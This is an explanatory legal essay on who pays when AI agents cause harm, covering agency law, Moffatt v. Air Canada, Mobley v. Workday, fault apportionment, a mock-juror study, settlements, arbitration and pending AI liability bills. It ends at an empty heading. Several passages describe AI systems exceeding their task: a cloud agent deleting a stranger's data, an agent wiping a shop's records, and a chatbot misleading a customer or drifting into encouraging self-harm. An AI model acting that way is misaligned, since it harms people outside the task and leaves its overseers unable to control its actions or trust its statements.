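A jury that blames an AI agent for a loss cannot make the agent pay, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has ruled on whether AI systems are persons or things, it has treated them as things.

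American courts hear some cases against property, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). These suits let a court decide who gets the property when its owner is absent or unknown, without holding the property itself responsible. Suing an AI agent would be pointless for a victim, because the agent owns nothing. A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as legislatures did with companies, but this would help victims only if the law also required those systems to have money or insurance.

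When a thing causes harm, courts therefore look for a person behind it. If they find nobody responsible, the victim bears the loss.

### From the agent's act to a person

In the cloud-agent hypothetical, the victim's simplest claim against the business is that the business itself was careless, perhaps because it gave the agent more access than the job required or ignored an alert. This claim requires no new law. Neither it nor a product liability claim against the developer depends on whether the agent resembles an employee.

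Vicarious liability would help the victim more, because an employer must pay for an employee's tort even if it chose and supervised the employee well. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for applying the same rule to AI agents in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* If a business had to pay for a clerk's mistakes but not for an AI agent's, it could reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an AI agent.

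Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires someone else's tort, and an AI agent can't commit one. A judge would have to ask whether the act would have been careless if a person had done it, much as some scholars propose for self-driving cars. However, a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, describes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways that nobody expected. The comment is twenty years old, but a cautious judge could still rely on it to reject the comparison with a person.

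A judge who accepted the comparison with a human worker would also have to decide what kind of worker the agent resembles. A business is usually not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, such as a plumber, because it doesn't control how the plumber works. An AI agent chooses its own steps, as a plumber does, but the business can change its instructions, restrict its access or stop its work at any moment, as it could with an employee.

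Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, emphasises that under the Restatement a right to control the work is enough to make someone an employer, even if they rarely use it. On that reading, most businesses that deploy AI agents would resemble employers. But Chang also cites a federal appeals court that required much more intrusive control over an employee than over other kinds of legal agent.

Agency law also determines when one person's promise binds another. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. A business therefore can't cancel a purchase by its AI agent just because nobody approved it, though it may have a defence if the seller should have recognised a mistake.

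### The airline's chatbot

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI system is a Canadian case over a few hundred dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the chatbot's answer correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after a trip. Moffatt paid 1,630 Canadian dollars for a round trip from Vancouver to Toronto, and the airline refused a partial refund.

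In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care to give its customer accurate information and had failed to do so. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Because the claim was for misrepresentation, Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss.

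The case is famous for a defence that Air Canada may not have intended. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so it treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement and did not need to compare the chatbot to an employee.

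*Moffatt* is a good guide to what happens when a company's AI system misleads a customer, but it has little weight as precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it never supplied the contract. A company that produced clear terms might do better. The tribunal also did not have to consider the liability of the chatbot's developer or a claim by an injured person who was not a customer.

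### Mobley v. Workday

An American case has gone further in making a software supplier answer for decisions that customers delegated to its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them, and that some rejections arrived within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

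Federal employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She reasoned in part that an employer can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving those about the software's unequal effects.

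Lin distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, from a spreadsheet that an employer could use to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer makes the decision. Chang proposes that a supplier whose software only makes recommendations should also count as an agent if recruiters almost always follow them, because the supplier has then in effect made the decision. A company that publishes a model for others to run themselves would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

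Under Lin's ruling, the legal agent would be Workday, a company that can be sued and can pay damages, although Chang's title may give the impression that it is the algorithm. The ruling also depends on the words "any agent" in the employment statutes, and negligence law has no equivalent phrase. A developer whose cloud agent destroys a stranger's data would not be liable just because a business had delegated its cost-cutting to the agent.

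Chang argues persuasively that the agency theory is secure, even though regulators withdrew their guidance on AI hiring in 2025, because it rests on the statute's text and the common law. Chang also finds support in the agreement of three "independent drafters": Lin, California's civil rights regulator and Mobley's own lawyers. This second argument is much weaker, because the lawyers have an interest in the result and both they and the regulator wrote after Lin had ruled.

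The case is still far from a decision on whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a judge allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and refuse further group claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most people in the group, and that each employer chose whether to switch the features on. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the agency theory could survive, but thousands of people might have to pursue it separately, and few claims would be worth the cost.

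### Where the plan went wrong

Lin's distinction concerns who made the decision. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more detailed test for AI agents, based on the point where the agent departed from what the human had authorised. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together when their plans fit together and each responds to what the other does. Yao doesn't think AI agents really share plans with people, but users often behave as if they did, and harm can follow when the two sides' plans diverge.

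Yao sorts these interactions by who plans what, and compares each type with an existing legal rule:

| Who plans what | Yao's example | Legal comparison | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person controls each step | A text editor | A faulty tool | The supplier, if the tool was defective |
| A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | Asked to arrange a talk or meetings at Davos, an agent agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the steps |
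| The AI system advises and a person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, unless the system hid its uncertainty |
| The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employee who abandons work for a private errand | The developer, through products liability |

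A court would classify a harmful step by reading the agent's log. It would check whether a person had set a goal, whether the recorded steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission, and whether it did something risky without asking for confirmation. Yao also proposes a standard of care under which developers should build agents that ask before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check during long tasks that they are still doing what the user wanted, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

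The developer is the main target for liability in the cloud-agent case whatever the log shows, but the log could affect whether the business is liable too. If it shows that the agent mistook the victim's data for unused storage on its customer's bill, the deletion was an unauthorised step towards an authorised goal, and the business might share liability if it had knowingly given the agent broad powers. If nothing in the log connects the deletion to saving money, Yao would treat it as outside the agent's assigned task and release the business from vicarious liability.

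The comparisons with human workers don't explain why the developer should pay. If a contractor is careless, or an employee causes a crash on a private errand, the victim can sue that person. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao must rely on products liability, and American courts have not settled whether an agent is a product. An agent also has no private life, which is a problem for the errand comparison because courts consider partly whether employees were serving themselves or their employer.

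Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against actual court decisions, that users may get used to approving every request, and that the company most likely to be liable often controls the log. To address the last problem, Yao proposes that courts hold missing records against whoever was supposed to keep them. This is realistic because judges already do it when companies destroy evidence. The framework is probably more useful for predicting which evidence will matter than for predicting who will win. Most judges will find it easier to ask a jury whether the business and the developer took reasonable care.

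### Splitting a $100,000 loss

When several parties are at fault, the jury usually assigns each one a percentage of the fault, which is called apportionment. Suppose an agent causes a loss of $100,000 that nobody can divide into separate injuries. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim for keeping no backup, 20% to the developer and 70% to the business that deployed the agent. The business's share includes the fault of the employee who instructed the agent.

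Courts first account for the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, a victim who suffers a $100,000 loss and is 10% at fault can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, which survives in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., any fault by the victim normally defeats a negligence claim. Most states reduce the victim's recovery by their share of fault but bar it entirely once that share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. With a 50% bar, a victim with the same loss recovers $51,000 if 49% at fault and nothing if 50% at fault.

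Another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that defendant must then try to recover the others' shares. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault.

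| Rule | Most the developer can owe | Most the business can owe | Most the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $20,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability only above 50% | $20,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

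If both companies can pay, the victim gets the same amount under the first three rules. If the business has no money, the victim collects $20,000 under several liability and $90,000 under full joint and several liability, all of it from the developer.

Florida generally uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation in *Benavides*. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses but not for pain and suffering. A company that lost data there could therefore collect its whole loss from a developer with a small share of the fault, unless the economic loss rule blocked the claim. The European Union's new product liability directive also allows joint and several liability when more than one company is liable for the same damage.

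Treating the agent as an employee would also affect these sums, because courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case described by Nguyen and colleagues, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, so the employer became liable for the whole award. If jurors could assign fault to an AI agent and a court added it to the deployer's share, the deployer could also cross such a threshold.

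Many states also let jurors assign a share of the fault to someone who isn't in the lawsuit, such as an unidentified hacker. Under several liability, the victim usually can't collect that share from anyone else. A defendant therefore gains by blaming an absent human, and California's AB 316 still allows this.

In May 2026, Colorado passed a law that, according to Nguyen and colleagues, divides liability between AI developers and deployers by their relative fault. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers only claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. A rejected job applicant in Colorado might benefit from it, but it wouldn't apply to a claim over deleted cloud data. It matters to forecasters mainly because other legislatures might copy it for ordinary torts.

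### Contracts that move the bill

A contract may change who finally pays after a court divides liability. Companies that do business together often agree on an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other side for certain claims. In the several liability example, the business owes $70,000 and the developer $20,000. If the business has promised to cover any claim arising from its use of the agent, it must also reimburse the developer's $20,000, so it pays $90,000 in total.

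The contract could instead favour the business. If the developer has promised to cover claims about malfunctions up to a limit of $50,000, it must reimburse that much of the business's bill. The developer then pays $70,000 in total and the business pays $20,000. Neither contract reduces what the victim can collect.

Chang uses indemnities to answer the objection that treating suppliers as agents would ruin the software industry. Workday already negotiates them with its more than 10,000 customers, so the companies can move the risk to whoever will carry it more cheaply. This works for a large employer with its own lawyers, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms and may not realise what it has promised to cover. Courts offer some protection, since they often refuse to apply an indemnity to the protected company's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

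These contracts are mostly private, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the verdict may still be wrong about which company pays. A developer with strong indemnities may also fight a case differently from one that expects to pay the judgment itself.

### How mock jurors reassign the AI's share

Real verdict forms have no line for the AI system, so they don't reveal how much blame jurors would have given it. Nguyen and colleagues investigated this with 199 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000:

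- A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's suggestion to fast. He ignores the plan's advice to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The system later reproduces parts of it for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
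- A restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server that he shares with an electronics shop. The system deletes the shop's records to free up space. The shop's owner had ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

In every story, one company had both developed and deployed the AI system, and the researchers call it the deployer. In the first phase, participants learned a simplified legal test of fault and divided the blame among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second phase, they learned that the AI system was not a legal person and divided the blame again among the other three. In the third phase, they learned how fault translates into money and made a final division using a live calculator.

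Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some of the fault at least once. Blame for the AI system was most common for the leaked novel and the deleted records, appearing in nearly 40% of answers to each. Whether people blamed the AI system had little to do with how much they thought of AI as having a mind.

Three participants initially divided the blame for the leaked novel in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they could no longer blame the AI system, they reassigned its 15% in different ways. The last column shows what the victim could recover under comparative negligence if everyone can pay.

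| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved blame towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The proportional shares are each original share divided by the 85% that did not go to the AI system, so the deployer's becomes 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%. The participant in the last row gave the deployer less blame than before, although the only new information was that its product could not be at fault. Under several liability, the deployer would owe $30,000 instead of the $55,000 in the first row.

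Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) gave at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The number is high partly because it includes people who raised all the other shares in proportion, as American courts usually do when a party can't pay. The deployer got less than its proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%), excluding two that had given the AI system all the blame and so left no other shares to scale up. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the deployer when they can't blame its product.

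Learning the rules made little difference. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a threshold, 10 crossed it in the last phase, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned only rules without thresholds. Nine of those ten changes helped the victim. None of the people who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One participant lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and otherwise repeated their earlier explanation. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified it with an assumption that wasn't in the story.

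Across all the rules combined, learning about a threshold raised the proportion of answers on the side that favored the victim by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. That is plausible but not well established. In some conditions, few participants gave first answers close enough to the threshold to have much reason to cross it, and the survey reminded everyone of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault where doing so would bar recovery.

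The percentages are a weak basis for predicting an actual verdict because the participants differed from a real jury. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least a hundred studies on Prolific. They read one paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and didn't discuss their answers with anyone. On a real jury, someone who wanted to shift blame to the victim would have to persuade the others. Real jurors are also never allowed to formally blame the AI system and then told by a judge that they can't.

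The story about the deleted records is still useful because it closely resembles the cloud-agent case. In the second phase, participants gave the shop's owner an average of 41% of the fault. In most states he could still recover the other 59%, but in a state with contributory negligence he would get nothing. A stranger whose data a cloud agent destroyed should recover more, because he never shared a server or ignored a warning. But a defence lawyer will certainly ask about the victim's backups.

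## Settlements, arbitration and statutes that keep courts from deciding

Most cases end before a jury can divide the blame for an AI agent's mistake. The parties may settle, or their contract may require private arbitration. A legislature may also resolve a legal question before any court does. Some kinds of dispute are much more likely than others to end in these ways, so the cases that courts decide are not typical of disputes as a whole.

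### When a dispute goes to trial

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, which became one of the most cited law articles ever written. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model. A case goes to trial if the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than a settlement would save them, as a share of the damages:

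Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

Pₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the combined cost to both sides of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages.

Suppose a cloud agent destroys a company's data and the company sues the developer for $10 million. Settling would save each side $700,000 in legal costs, or $1.4 million together, which is 14% of the damages. They will settle unless the company's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 14 percentage points higher than the developer's estimate.

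- **The victim estimates 60% and the developer 50%.** The victim expects a trial to bring in $6 million minus the extra $700,000, or $5.3 million. The developer expects it to cost $5 million plus $700,000, or $5.7 million. Both prefer any settlement between those figures.
- **The victim estimates 70% and the developer 50%.** The victim now wants at least $6.3 million, and the developer still won't pay more than $5.7 million. They go to trial.

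In the model, the two sides always reach a deal when one would benefit both, but real negotiations sometimes fail even then. The model also implies that suits over AI agents should settle less often than routine ones, because lawyers with no similar cases to consult can easily disagree by 20 points.

### Why decided cases are a biased sample

In Priest and Klein's model, trials consist mostly of close cases. The model orders disputes on a line by how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on it, and each side can only estimate where its own case lies. A victim who thinks the case lies exactly at the standard estimates a 50% chance of winning. A developer whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts the victim's chance at 16%, so they disagree by 34 points and go to trial. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the chances are about 2% and 0.1%,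 and the two sides disagree too little to have much reason for a trial.

If both sides could estimate almost perfectly, only the very closest cases would be left. Plaintiffs would then win about half of them whatever the law required, provided that both sides had the same amount at stake. This is the article's most famous prediction, but most studies have found other win rates. Priest and Klein had assumed that 99% of cases settled because only 1% reached trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, since judges end many cases by ruling on motions. (The 34% that Lera and colleagues counted probably misses some private settlements.)

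Later models, in which one side knows more than the other, seem to fit AI cases better. The developer has the agent's logs and can settle when they look bad and go to trial when they look good. Doctors and their insurers may behave similarly. In a malpractice study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried cases. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. The effect did not appear in New York City injury cases, where the average settlement was almost the same as the average trial award multiplied by the plaintiffs' chance of winning.

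If AI developers select cases this way, the first trials will make them look more careful than they are. Rulings on motions to dismiss are probably a less biased sample, because developers often file these motions before the victim has seen any logs. A forecaster can still learn something from win rates, especially when they change over time in the same kind of court.

### Paying to avoid a precedent

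A large developer expects to face the same legal question many times, but a victim usually sues once. Suppose that losing the $10 million case would also set a precedent that costs the developer $20 million in later claims. With a 50% chance of losing, the developer now expects a trial to cost $15.7 million (half of $30 million, plus $700,000). That is well above the $6.3 million the victim would accept, so the case that would have gone to trial settles.

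A developer can also gain from a precedent. If winning would save it $20 million by discouraging other plaintiffs, then at a 50% chance of winning, this potential gain offsets the risk of setting a bad precedent, and the case goes to trial after all. The law professor Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that frequent litigants can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to produce favourable rules. Early appeals court decisions on AI agents may therefore favour developers more than the whole set of disputes would justify.

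Some plaintiffs are less willing to settle for money because they want a court ruling. The advocacy group suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in seeks an injunction and no damages. A state attorney general may also want a public judgment, though the states that sued Meta accepted $17 billion and new safety measures instead.

### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

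Lawyers can still cite Judge Conway's order, but Calvert lists three questions the settlements left open: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, how to prove that it caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes. No court finally decided whether Google was liable for an app it had not released.

The suits against OpenAI now raise the same questions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to contact people close to him, crisis lines or other sources of help. A jury could take this as proof that the safeguards worked, or that the system had detected the danger and should have ended the conversations.

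### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports.

Based on the known figures, the cost of running the service seems to have been a bigger problem than the lawsuits. From January to August the company spent $56.1 million on computing, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits may have made it harder to find new investors, but the bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability destroys AI companies.

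A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against the company, though generally not against other defendants such as Google. The company is also asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer will generally get the app without the old lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims will have to seek a share of the sale price.

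That share may be small. The winning bid for the app was worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The app bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two sales would raise about $45 million in cash. Secured lenders and the bankruptcy lawyers normally get paid before people with unresolved injury claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

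### Arbitration and liability caps

When people sign up for an AI service, they often agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides but sets no precedent, and it often stays confidential. A court can overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as corruption. The Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) also lets companies use arbitration clauses to stop customers from bringing class actions.

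Terms of service often limit damages too. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240.

Courts don't always enforce such caps. Under the Restatement, the seller of a new product can't use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuring someone. California's supreme court held in 2025 that a company can't limit the damages it owes for wilful injury. But courts usually enforce caps on liability for financial losses between businesses. If a cloud agent deletes a customer's data, that customer may recover less than a stranger with the same loss.

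Children can usually cancel contracts they have signed, though companies may still try to enforce them. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the company had also tried to limit her claim to $100, which it denied.

An arbitration clause or liability cap in a contract generally doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court applied this principle when it let a government agency sue an employer even though the worker concerned had agreed to arbitrate. A developer therefore can't use its terms of service to force California's attorney general, or the victim in the cloud-agent hypothetical, into arbitration.

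People whose claims depend on a customer's rights have a harder time avoiding the customer's arbitration agreement. Florida's supreme court held in 2013 that a nursing home resident's arbitration agreement also bound his family in a suit over his death. An AI developer could cite that decision against the family of an adult user.

Arbitration therefore adds a second bias, which may favour plaintiffs. If customers' complaints go to arbitrators, a larger share of public rulings will involve strangers, children and governments, who never accepted the developer's terms. Such victims can be much harder to blame for the harm, as Tesla's defeat in *Benavides* shows.

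### The push in Congress

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). His own bill is much narrower than the strict liability this suggests. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence.

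The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking penalties apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the effort as bipartisan. Hawley had introduced the bill with Democrat Chris Murphy by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

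At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that existing hacking laws may not reach AI companies because those laws often require proof of intent. He thought state tort law could handle many cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the Republicans on the panel were closer to the White House and emphasised competition with China. The day before, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", which means a victim can't enforce them in court.

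An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it classifies AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue, for example over a defective design or a missing warning. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies an AI system, so a business that retrained a model could be liable as a developer.

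### Pre-emption

Congress can also override state law (pre-emption). The AI LEAD Act would do so only where state law conflicts with it, and would let states give victims stronger protection, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

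In September senators were negotiating a different draft, which would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers would have a federal duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

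The wording of such a bill could decide many lawsuits. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat safety rules, which covered "a law or regulation," did not block an ordinary tort suit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones did block such a suit. The phrase in the House draft is closer to the one in *Sprietsma*, so it might suspend a statute written for AI, such as California's AB 316, but leave ordinary negligence law in force. A federal duty of care that only the government can enforce would be worse for victims if it also replaced their state claims.

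Broad pre-emption has failed before. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it.

### Safe harbours and state laws

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI system with a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. Juries now decide how to divide fault between a developer and a professional, and the Act would settle that question in advance.

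States have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for harms caused by AI. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people harmed by an AI system they weren't using, if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The bill did not pass that year.

| Measure | Status | Question a court would no longer have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | Introduced by October 1, 2026 | Do federal hacking penalties apply to companies that deploy AI agents to commit crimes? |
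| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Is an AI system a product? |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Released in June 2026 | Can states enforce their own laws on developing AI models? |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Does a developer have a federal duty to take reasonable steps? |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025 | Does the developer share the blame when a professional relies on its AI system? |
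| Rhode Island's strict liability bill | Not passed in 2025 | Was the developer careless towards a stranger? |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026 | Must the operator have a plan for users who talk about suicide? |
| Texas' AI law (HB 149) | In force since January 2026 | Is following a recognised risk standard a defence against state penalties? |

The two laws in force are narrow. California's lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but it covers only companion chatbots. The defence in Texas's law applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general, not to victims' tort claims.

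### Putting a statute into a forecast

A forecaster should treat a new statute as a separate event with its own probability and date. Congress typically enacts only a few percent of the bills introduced, and any bill it hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce the bill, but it must start again.

The date matters because a new liability rule usually applies only to later harms. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts should presume this unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the Constitution forbids new criminal penalties for past acts. Hawley's bill therefore can't make the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a crime if it wasn't one already.

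Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a court will treat an AI agent as a product under existing law, and a 10% chance that Congress will pass a law by the end of 2028 that classifies AI agents as products for harms that occur after it passes. For an accident in 2026, the probability that the court treats the agent as a product stays at 50%, even if the court rules in 2030. For an accident in 2029, it is 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 50% = 55%.

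Statutes that protect defendants are more likely to apply retroactively. A 2005 federal law required courts to dismiss many pending suits against gun makers. Section 230 barred Kenneth Zeran's claim even though the posts about him appeared before Congress passed the statute. A forecaster should therefore read a bill's effective date clause before assuming that the bill won't affect existing cases.

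Court decisions also affect how likely legislatures are to pass a statute. Congress passed Section 230 after Prodigy lost in court, and Congress later protected gun makers after cities began suing them. A very large verdict against an AI developer could lead the industry to press for a federal safe harbour, while a ruling that denies a sympathetic victim any compensation could build support for the AI LEAD Act.

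## Combining the steps into a probability forecast

In a lawsuit over an AI agent, the plaintiff has to win on several questions in a row. A forecaster can build a probability tree by giving each answer a probability and multiplying the probabilities along every route that ends with the developer paying. The result is only as accurate as these guesses, but two people who disagree about it can find the step where their estimates differ.

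### Choosing a question with a clear answer

A forecast question needs a jurisdiction, a date and a specific event, so "courts will hold AI developers liable" is too vague to score. For the cloud-agent case, the question could be whether a federal trial court in California, applying that state's law, will by the end of 2030 order the developer to pay damages for the deleted data. The forecaster should also decide in advance how to treat ambiguous outcomes. Here, a partial award counts as a yes, a judgment counts even if the developer appeals, and a settlement cancels the question.

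The rules for resolving a question can matter more than the forecast. In the Good Judgment Open question *In Gonzalez v. Google LLC, will the Supreme Court rule that Section 230…*, forecasters gave a 95.6% chance that the Court would not rule against Google on immunity for YouTube's recommendations. The question would also resolve as "No" if the Court decided the case without addressing the issue, which is what happened in May 2023. Anyone who read the forecast as a 95.6% chance that the Court would uphold Google's immunity misread it.

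Lawyers can disagree about what a court has already decided. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling similarly, but a commentary on Mondaq says the product question remained open. A forecast question about whether a court will "hold that AI is a product" therefore needs a rule for how to count limited and preliminary rulings.

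### Starting from a base rate

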